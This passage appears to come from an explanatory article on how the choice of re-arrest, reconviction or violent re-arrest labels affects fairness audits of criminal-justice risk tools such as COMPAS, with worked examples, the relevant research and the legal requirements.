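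A second test, which compares the groups separately at each score, is even more sensitive to unrecorded reoffending. COMPAS passes comfortably on the recorded data (p = 0.49), but relabelling 20 white defendants, under 1% of the total, as reoffenders makes it fail if all 20 have a score of 8. The Black and white re-arrest rates already differ most at that score. When Fogliato and colleagues capped the hidden reoffenders at a tenth of the recorded ones at each score, the number needed rose only to 30, with scores of 6, 7 and 8.

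These numbers are small partly because of how significance tests work. A gap at one score can turn a pass into a fail even if the tool's other scores are well calibrated, and a larger sample makes smaller gaps significant. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt a pass than to conclude that COMPAS is badly miscalibrated for reoffending.

Hidden reoffending can also turn a fail into a pass. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing gave Fogliato and colleagues data on offenders sentenced from 2004 to 2006, and they built their own risk score from it. Among 31,607 white offenders in the test data, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. The regression gave a negative coefficient for white offenders, meaning that they were re-arrested less often than Black offenders with the same score. The score therefore overestimated white offenders' risk of re-arrest. (One passage of the paper states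 the reverse, but adding hidden white reoffenders could not then remove the gap.)

Adding 1,001 hidden white reoffenders is enough for the score to pass the calibration test at every level. They would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders, so the apparent miscalibration would disappear if police caught 93% of white reoffenders and all Black ones. In the regression, the score could be calibrated at *α* values between about 0.03 and 0.13, for some placements of the hidden reoffenders. Above that range, it could underestimate white offenders' risk.

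If an agency lowered white offenders' scores to match their re-arrest rates, it would widen the racial gap in scores. It would also make the scores less accurate if police miss a slightly larger share of white reoffenders. A detection gap of 7% is plausible for a caseload with many drug offences. For robbery and assault, police records suggest that Black offenders escape arrest more often than white offenders, in which case the miscalibration is worse than the audit shows.

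### Can the data reveal how much is missing?

Some methods try to estimate hidden reoffending from the records themselves. One assumes that at least some people are certain to reoffend. If a model then gives the riskiest people an 85% chance of re-arrest, the other 15% must be reoffenders whom police missed. Applied to the COMPAS data with four kinds of model, this method estimated that police missed 12% to 18% of white reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders.

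A stricter version assumes that a person's age, sex and record determine exactly whether they reoffend, and it gave estimates of 54% to 55% for white reoffenders and 42% to 44% for Black reoffenders. The two sets of estimates differ so much because neither assumption is realistic and the models predict poorly (about 66% accuracy). Fogliato and colleagues don't treat either set as a measurement, so the estimates are also weak evidence for the direction of the racial difference.

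Later work has made it easier to change the assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes software that takes a causal diagram, a maximum share of wrong labels and any further assumptions, then searches for the highest and lowest fairness measures consistent with them. The software reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' limits for a model trained on the COMPAS data. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) also use causal diagrams to work out when a stand-in outcome can support conclusions about fairness for the true outcome.

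Fawkes and colleagues also made the opposite assumption, that every label error was a false positive and no reoffender escaped detection. They consider this less realistic for recidivism, but it tests the effect of false arrests. If 5% of Black defendants in Broward County had a new arrest without reoffending, the true false positive rate for Black defendants would be between 41% and 50%, still far above the 23% rate for white defendants.

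In another run, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that the chance of a label error didn't depend on any personal characteristic other than race. This made the limits much narrower and left only one possible value for the false negative rate, as in the row of the COMPAS table with 154 people marked high risk. A narrow range can therefore come from a convenient assumption instead of good data. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to begin with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which ones the result depends on.

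In tests of models on 14 datasets from several fields, predictive parity was the measure most sensitive to wrong labels, followed by measures based on error rates. The most robust was demographic parity, which requires only that the tool mark the same share of each group high risk. Wrong labels and missing people can also compound each other's effects. On a dataset about income, allowing for 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing raised the worst-case gap in error rates to its maximum. A pretrial audit has both problems, because it has no outcomes for detained defendants and its labels miss undetected offences.

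Auditors who want estimates instead of limits can use statistical models that allow for errors in a yes-or-no outcome, such as the R packages described in *COMBO and COMMA* (2025).

### The limits with a conviction label

The assumption that positive labels are correct is more plausible for convictions than for arrests, because courts clear some people who were wrongly arrested. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions because, it argues, people with positive labels almost certainly did reoffend. It accepts that the label misses undetected crimes. But "almost certainly" is too confident, because a high share of convictions come from guilty pleas, and some people plead guilty to get out of jail.

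The second assumption is harder to defend when the label is reconviction. An auditor could suppose that police catch every Black reoffender, but court records would show that many arrests of Black people do not end in conviction. Each group therefore needs its own *α*, and both are larger than they were for re-arrest because they now include reoffenders who were arrested but not convicted.

Suppose courts had convicted 60% of the re-arrested white defendants in Broward County at every score. There would be 580 people with positive labels, and reaching the same total of 1,260 reoffenders would require 680 hidden ones. The true false negative rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 76%, compared with 37% to 60% under the re-arrest label. (The simple formula would give a lower limit of 22%, but that would require more hidden reoffenders with high-risk marks than there are people with such marks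 and no conviction.)

An auditor who has both labels can use the scores of people who were re-arrested but not convicted. In this example there are 386 of them. If all 386 were guilty, only the other 294 hidden reoffenders would have unknown scores, and the range would return to 37% to 60%. The auditor could repeat the calculation assuming that half of the 386 were guilty, or none, to separate uncertainty about the courts from uncertainty about undetected crime.

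### Adding simulated crimes to arrest records

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many crimes are missing from real records and adds them. It compares the scores of people with similar past offending, whereas Fogliato and colleagues' limits concern what people did after the tool scored them.

Suppose police make an arrest for one in ten drug offences by group A and one in twenty by group B. Two arrests then represent about 20 offences in group A and 40 in group B. A tool that counts arrests would look fair if we compared people with two arrests each. But if two people have each committed 20 offences, the one from group A will have about two arrests and the one from group B about one, so the tool will give the person from group A a higher score.

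The real records come from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012. Zilka and colleagues sampled 10,000 people and used published formulas to calculate four scores for each. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that scores the risk of any new arrest and of a new violent arrest separately. The other two came from the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a British tool. The records lacked some inputs, such as employment and length of residence for the Virginia tool.

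They first matched Black and white people of the same sex and age band (18 to 29, or 30 and over) who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. They then took the difference in average scores within each set and averaged these differences across sets.

To add the missing crimes, they estimated the share of offences that lead to arrest for each race, sex and age group. For drug offences and drink-driving, the estimates came from a national survey that asks people about their own behaviour and arrests. For violence, sexual offences and some property crime, they came from the national victim survey. Dividing a group's arrests by its arrest rate gives its total number of crimes. People without an arrest record committed some of these, so the number to add is:

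Unrecorded crimes = *λ* × (arrests / arrest rate) − arrests

*λ* is the share of crimes that the method assigns to people with arrest records. If a group has 1,000 drug arrests and an arrest rate of 5% per offence, its members committed 20,000 drug offences. With a *λ* of 0.5, people in the records committed 10,000 of these, so 9,000 are missing from the records. Zilka and colleagues distributed the missing crimes at random within each group, giving more to people who already had arrests for the same type of crime, and then repeated the matching using recorded and simulated crimes together.

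The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, on average, than those of matched white people, as a percentage of each tool's score range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on recorded and simulated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
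| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps thus rise from 0.5–2.8 percentage points to roughly 4.5–11.0, the range in the paper's abstract. They are modest in the tools' own units: a gap of 7.1% on the first score, which runs from 1 to 6, is about a third of a point, and the largest gap is about half a point on the Virginia tool. But an average increase of a third of a point would move a sizeable minority of people up a level, and some could cross a cutoff for detention.

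The increase was larger for men than for women. For women under 30, the changes were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Gaps between Hispanic and white people hardly rose on any tool, and some fell. However, the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders for separate estimates, so Zilka and colleagues used white arrest rates for violence and property crime. The results for Hispanic people also changed a good deal with the settings.

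The Black-white result was more stable. Zilka and colleagues varied *λ* from 0.3 to 1. They also varied how much weight past arrests had in distributing crimes, how long past arrests counted, and how people were grouped by number of offences. The gaps changed somewhat but remained. The main results use a *λ* of 1, which assigns every crime to someone with an arrest record. Estimating *λ* from data gave slightly smaller gaps, but the estimates are crude. The estimate for drug offences uses the share of previously arrested people who admitted a recent offence, rather than the share of all offences that such people committed.

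Because the arrest rates were national, Zilka and colleagues tested what would happen if Harris County had larger racial differences. Multiplying Black arrest rates by five doubled the gap on the new-arrest score to 14.2 points. They did not test smaller differences, since these would not increase the harm, but an auditor would need to test them to find out whether the gap was real. Police records from 16 states suggest that for robbery and assault the racial difference may even be reversed.

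The rise in the violent-arrest score is consistent with those police records. That score gives points for any pending charge and any past conviction, so extra drug arrests can raise it. The simulation adds many drug offences because arrest rates for drug use are low. In these data, Black men were more likely than white men to be arrested for drug offences and drink-driving.

Drawing conclusions from this result about errors in predicting reoffending requires a further assumption. If people with the same past offending are equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, the gaps mean the tools overestimate Black people's risk relative to white people's. If past offending predicts future offending differently in the two groups, the gaps could be partly justified. The study has no record of later offences that could settle this.

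Matching on convictions instead of arrests would leave the estimated number of crimes the same. If 1,000 arrests represent 10,000 offences and courts convict in 300 of those cases, the conviction rate is 3% per offence. Dividing 300 by 3% gives 10,000 again. The starting comparison would change, however, because more crimes would be missing from the record and the racial difference in missing crimes would depend on both police and courts. Zilka and colleagues suspect that their results are conservative because the step from arrest to conviction probably adds disparity. But in California and in the national youth survey, arrests of Black people were less likely to end in conviction. For drug offences, conviction records might therefore reflect past conduct more evenly across racial groups than arrest records do.

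### When an extra input makes predictions worse

A developer who suspects that arrests are a biased label can't replace them with a list of offences, but can choose what information the model uses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed in a simulation that adding a person's neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of offending worse.

In an invented example, half the people in each of two areas commit 10 offences a year and the other half commit 2. Police make an arrest for 20% of offences in one area and 10% in the other. A person from one of these areas was arrested exactly once last year.

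| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this person is a frequent offender | 46% | 68% |
| Expected offences next year | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.13 | 0.75 |

Suppose two people each have one past arrest, but police make more arrests in the first person's area. The arrest is then weaker evidence of frequent offending for the first person than for the second. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score. Adding area to the model raises the first person's score, even though that person is likely to offend less.

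Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the same structure in their formal model. Policing and offending both affect arrests, and past offending is related to future offending. They set each of these three links to 0.4 on a standardised scale. If the neighbourhood has no effect on offending, the covariance between heavy policing and future arrests among people with the same past arrests is 0.31. The covariance with future offending is −0.06, the negative of the product of the three links. These opposite signs meet their condition for leaving the neighbourhood out.

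The smaller model is always better when the condition holds, but it can also be better when both signs are positive. In the linear model, leaving out neighbourhood reduces the average squared error for offending whenever neighbourhood's covariance with offending is less than half its covariance with arrest. With the same three links, that remains true until neighbourhood's own effect on offending reaches about 0.38, which is almost as strong as the effect of policing on arrests. Including an input can therefore make the predictions worse even when it is a real cause of offending.

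Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when arrest differs from offending only by independent random noise, extra information can't make the best prediction worse on average. Predictions can get worse when the added information, such as neighbourhood, affects whether police detect an offence.

They also trained two models on 25,918 real felony cases from a large American county, using re-arrest as the label. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The data didn't record actual offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions about how it varied with district. The model without district information predicted simulated offending better when people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, and the model with it did better when they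 were sufficiently more likely to offend.

The county data can't show which assumption is right, so this only tests how sensitive a design decision is to them. It isn't evidence that a particular tool should drop neighbourhood. Better evidence comes from medicine, where data exist on both the training label and something closer to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical costs and checked how many patients with serious health needs each would select for extra care. The one with 128 inputs found more of these patients than the one with 150, however many places the programme had.

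Removing inputs has its own risk. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that if a model lacks a relevant characteristic, related inputs can act as substitutes for it and create bias even when the labels are correct. This bias can be hard to distinguish from label bias in practice. If poverty in an area does increase offending, a model without neighbourhood as an input may give too much weight to the past arrests of people who have since moved away. Faulty labels are still worth correcting, since *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresenting the group in the data.

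Training on convictions may or may not solve the neighbourhood problem. If courts convict in 60% of cases from both areas in the example, the person in the heavily policed area can expect 0.68 convictions next year and the other person 0.45, so the person who is likely to offend less still ranks higher. But if prosecutors drop many weak cases from the heavily policed area and courts convict in only 30% of cases there, the figures are 0.34 and 0.45. Adding the area would then lower that person's score. A developer can't tell from conviction rates alone whether the new order is right, because the areas might also differ in offending.

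## Which label should an audit use?

No official record shows who reoffended, so an audit has to choose which errors to accept. A re-arrest label counts some people who committed no new offense, while a reconviction label misses more people who did reoffend. Most audits would do best to pick one main label that fits the decision the tool informs and report the others alongside it.

### The case for re-arrest

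An auditor can learn of a new arrest within days but may wait a year or more for the verdict. Arrest records are also more complete than conviction records. States told Goggins and DeBacco that, on average, about a third of recent arrests had no final disposition on file. Re-arrests also outnumber reconvictions, so the error rates are calculated from more people.

Whether re-arrest is also more accurate depends on why cases fail. If police arrest a man who beat his partner and the case fails because she refuses to testify, a re-arrest label correctly counts him as a recidivist, while a reconviction label does not. But a re-arrest label also counts someone police arrested by mistake.

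Suppose police re-arrest 100 people and courts convict 60 of them. The labels differ only for the other 40. If 30 of those 40 are guilty, re-arrest mislabels 10 of them and reconviction mislabels 30. If only 10 are guilty, re-arrest mislabels 30 and reconviction 10. Reconviction therefore makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of the re-arrested people without a conviction are innocent. (Wrongful convictions don't affect this comparison, because those people have positive labels either way.)

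The label with fewer mistakes can still give a worse comparison between groups if the dropped cases mostly involve guilty people in one group and innocent people in another.

### The case for reconviction

Singh and Castillo reject re-arrest labels because courts are better placed than police to establish whether someone committed an offence, and because police often arrest some demographic groups at higher rates than others. They add that training on re-arrests can reinforce bias through feedback loops. Unequal arrest rates are a weak argument for using reconviction labels instead, because nearly every conviction starts with an arrest, and courts reduce the bias in some places and add to it in others.

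The argument from legal proof is better, though most convictions come from guilty pleas rather than trials. It also draws on the presumption of innocence, which is a strong reason to keep unproven arrests out of a score. If a tool adds points for an arrest that ended in acquittal, the arrest counts against that same person, and training a model on such arrests can raise the scores of other people with similar records. If the auditor describes these people as re-arrested and not as reoffenders, the presumption is a weaker reason to keep unproven arrests out of an audit, where they change only the measured error rates.

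A conviction label also takes more work. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, has complex rules for assigning labels. Officials don't have the resources to update the labels regularly, so the tool often lacks recent training data. Singh and Castillo's labelling algorithm covered 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as the tool's current training set. Automation can therefore remove much of the work, but only after experts have checked the rules.

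### Violent re-arrest and the cost in precision

Violent re-arrest is closer to the harm that bail and parole decisions are mainly meant to prevent. But as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* points out, developers have to choose between plentiful data on all arrests and more meaningful but scarcer data on violent ones. Violent re-arrest can't be assumed to be free of racial bias either, because the evidence conflicts on whether police catch the same share of violent offenders in each racial group.

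The false negative rate is less precise when fewer people have the outcome. The table uses the invented groups A and B again, with 1,000 people each and false negative rates of 30% and 45%. These rates are assumed to be the same under every label, and 7% of each group is assumed to have a violent re-arrest, as in the federal probation data. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate.

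| Label | Positive labels, group A | Positive labels, group B | Standard error of group A's false negative rate | 95% margin of error for the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 500 | 400 | 2.0 points | ±6.3 points |
| Reconviction | 250 | 280 | 2.9 points | ±8.1 points |
| Violent re-arrest | 70 | 70 | 5.5 points | ±15.8 points |

An auditor could detect the 15-point gap between the groups with re-arrest or reconviction as the label, but could not rule out chance with violent re-arrest. A seven-point gap would be statistically significant only with re-arrest. The auditor would need about 7,100 people in each group to collect 500 violent re-arrests.

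Changing the label from re-arrest to reconviction lowers the standard error of the false positive rate in group A from 2.2 points to 1.8, because the narrower label leaves more people with negative labels. The standard error of the predictive value stays at about 2 points.

Precision matters less in a large audit. In Pennsylvania's accuracy table of 45,852 people, the standard error of the false negative rate is only about 0.3 points, so precision gives the state little reason to prefer re-arrest. Small groups are harder to audit precisely. The Catalan data include 655 releases of women over ten years, and 47% of those women recidivated. A typical year would give an auditor about 31 positive labels for women, so a false negative rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 8 points. A larger sample would reduce chance error but not label bias.

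Felony re-arrest is a possible compromise. In the New York data that Lum and Shah used, marijuana possession was the lead charge in 11% of all arrests but only 1% of felony arrests. Trespassing was the lead charge in 6% of all arrests and almost no felony arrests. Counting only felonies removes many arrests that depend heavily on police discretion. But drug crimes as a whole made up about 30% of both all arrests and felony arrests, because other drug charges were a larger share of the felonies. An auditor worried about drug enforcement has to exclude drug charges, which requires data on what each new arrest was for. Lum and Shah's data lacked this detail, so they could not build a narrower label.

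### Using several labels

If a disparity appears under re-arrest, reconviction and violent re-arrest, it probably does not come from the courts or minor offences. If it appears under re-arrest but not reconviction, the auditor has reason to examine what happened to the cases between arrest and verdict.

Agreement between labels is much weaker evidence about policing. In Lum and Shah's hypothetical example, police arrest every Black reoffender but only half of the white ones. If courts then convict and imprison the same share of those arrested in each group, the Black rates of re-arrest, reconviction and return to prison will all be twice the white rates, even though both groups reoffend equally. The labels agree because they all depend on the same arrests. Testing for bias in arrests requires other evidence, such as surveys, or calculations based on assumed numbers of undetected reoffenders.

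Testing a tool against several labels also raises the risk of a false alarm. Four labels, three fairness measures and two follow-up windows make 24 comparisons. If the tool were fair on all of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 71% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but a vendor or a critic could still pick whichever result suited them. Auditors should therefore name the main label before they see any results.

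### Should auditors use official records at all?

The AI Now Institute (2019), which studies the social effects of AI, and a racial justice centre at New York University's law school urged Pennsylvania to reject risk tools developed and validated on "inherently biased data". They argued that recidivism rates reflect how police and courts treat people, not racial differences in crime. A month earlier, the state had published its proposal to count only re-arrests that led to convictions, so this stricter label had not resolved their objection.

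That claim is too strong for homicide, given the racial gap in deaths. But they were right that accurate forecasts of recorded recidivism can reproduce the disparities already in the records.

The objection that the records are too biased to test a tool is mainly a reason not to use risk tools, since the same records would also be too biased to build one. It is a weaker reason not to audit a tool that an agency already uses, because even a flawed label can expose serious failures. Dropping the tool doesn't remove the bias if judges then make their own predictions from the same arrest records.

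Auditors can also make some checks without an outcome label. Lum and Shah compared the scores of all 92,004 defendants in their data, including those whom judges had kept in jail. The tool put 11% of Black defendants and about 5% of white defendants in the highest risk category, which made them ineligible for a supervised release programme. The comparison shows who stood to lose access to the programme, but not whether the difference in scores was justified.

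### Matching the label to the decision

A bail decision matters most for the period before the case ends, but audits of bail tools often cover a longer period. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues tested an experimental tool on more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. They counted new arrests over two years because longer periods can make predictions more stable. Only 36% of the defendants with a new arrest had one before the original case ended, so most of the positive labels describe arrests that came too late to be relevant to pretrial release.

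This affects the error rates as well as the base rates. The study found false positive rates of 23% for Black defendants, 17% for Hispanic defendants and 10% for white defendants. If the window had closed when each case ended, a high-risk defendant first re-arrested after that date would have counted as a false positive instead of a true positive. The published rates aren't enough to calculate how much this would have changed the gaps between groups.

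Ending the window with the case creates a different problem, because slow cases give people more time to be re-arrested. Suppose that each month, police re-arrest 2% of the released defendants who have not yet had a new arrest. Then about 8% of defendants whose cases last four months will be re-arrested before their cases end, compared with about 15% of those whose cases last eight. The developers of the New York tool that Lum and Shah audited tried to adjust for each person's days at risk. An auditor could also use the same short window for everyone, or report re-arrests per month of release.

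Reconviction is a poor label for monitoring a tool in its first year because many new arrests are still unresolved when a bail case ends. It is more practical in a later audit, since most of those arrests should be resolved within a year or so of the last one. In 2015, 87% of New York City's criminal cases ended within a year of arrest. For bail, the best main label is usually a violent re-arrest before the case ends, or a felony re-arrest without drug charges if there are too few violent ones. The auditor can then check the result against convictions in an earlier group of defendants.

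Sentencing and parole tools predict outcomes over several years, so the auditor can usually wait for the courts to decide new cases. Sentencing and parole decisions also determine how long someone loses their liberty, which strengthens the case for requiring legal proof. A reasonable main label is a new offence within three or five years that leads to a conviction, which Pennsylvania also requires.

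Parole audits should still report re-arrests for new crimes. A prosecutor may drop a new charge because revoking parole will return the person to prison anyway, and a conviction label would then miss the offence.

### Can developers correct for a biased label?

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* distinguishes the outcome a model predicts, re-arrest, from the outcome a judge cares about, usually a new violent crime. On this view, COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not as a measure of re-arrest. The paper therefore proposes that developers compensate for biased arrest data with a fairness constraint, a rule that the model's predictions must satisfy. A constrained model may be less accurate at predicting re-arrest but no less accurate at predicting reoffending.

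The article reports tests of two constraints, demographic parity (equal shares of each group marked high risk) and equalised odds (equal error rates across groups). According to the article, a constraint could correct too much or too little, but it does not reduce public safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests.

That condition is hard to check because nobody knows the true offending rates. The article estimates that race accounts for a gap of 12% to 19% between otherwise similar people in the COMPAS data, and cites another study that found a gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. It treats the closeness of these figures as a strong indication, not proof, that biased arrests explain the COMPAS gap. But a disparity in pretrial detention is weak evidence about whom police arrest, and people who look similar in the data may differ in unrecorded ways.

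Demographic parity requires a tool to mark equal shares of Black and white defendants as high risk. In Broward County, this would match the groups' actual reoffending rates, which would be equal if police caught white reoffenders about 77% as often as Black ones. If police caught white reoffenders 90% as often and caught every Black reoffender, 44% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants would have reoffended, and demographic parity would overcorrect. Raw police records from 16 states suggest that police catch white violent offenders more often than Black ones. If so, demographic parity could move a violence score in the wrong direction.

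Equalised odds has a different weakness, because the developer has to measure error rates against a label. In Lum and Shah's example, the perfect predictor of re-arrest has no errors when re-arrest is the label, so equalised odds would not remove the two-to-one racial disparity in whom it marks as high-risk.

Using a better label, where one exists, is a more direct remedy than making an adjustment of unknown size. The article says that developers should avoid data as racially skewed as drug arrests. It also argues that a provider whose tool has produced discriminatory results should have to prove that the outcome variable is adequate. This proposal is easier to defend than the constraints because it doesn't require anyone to know how biased arrests are.

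### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies tools that predict reoffending as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data behind such tools to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for their intended purpose. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and examine the data for bias. The Act doesn't prohibit either label, but these rules would require a provider that trained a tool on re-arrests to explain how well re-arrests represent reoffending.

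These duties don't yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for tools of this kind by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the data requirements unchanged. The whole Act is expected to be in effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

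In the United States, the rules vary by state. A California law passed in 2019 requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years and to test them for bias by gender, race and ethnicity. The law refers to the risk that a person will commit a new offence, but agencies can test this only against records. An Idaho law from the same year gives the public access to the data behind pretrial tools, including the data that developers used to validate them.

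Neither state law specifies whether agencies should use re-arrest or reconviction. Two California counties could both comply while using different labels, so readers could not fairly compare their published error rates.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give readers enough detail to reconstruct the label and see how far the findings depend on it:

- **Definition.** The report should list the offences that count and say whether the label requires an arrest, a charge or a conviction. It should also explain how the auditor treated technical violations, diversion and arrests in other states.
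- **Follow-up window.** Readers need to know when the window starts and ends, which date must fall inside it, and when the auditor stopped collecting court results. They also need to know how the auditor handled time in custody.
- **Missing dispositions.** The auditor should give the share of arrests without a recorded outcome in each group, and the results with those cases counted first as convictions and then as non-convictions.
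- **Results under each label.** The report should identify the main label and give the four cell counts for each group, so that readers can calculate whichever fairness measure they prefer. Each rate needs a margin of error.
- **Conviction probability.** The auditor should report *c* for each group, separately for people marked high and low risk.
- **Label bias needed to reverse the finding.** Under the re-arrest label, the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 22% in group B. If police caught every reoffender in group B, about 190 hidden reoffenders in group A would close the gap, assuming the tool marked them high risk as often as it marked re-arrested people. That would mean police had caught about 72% of group A's reoffenders. If the tool had marked all of the hidden reoffenders high risk, about 117 would be enough.
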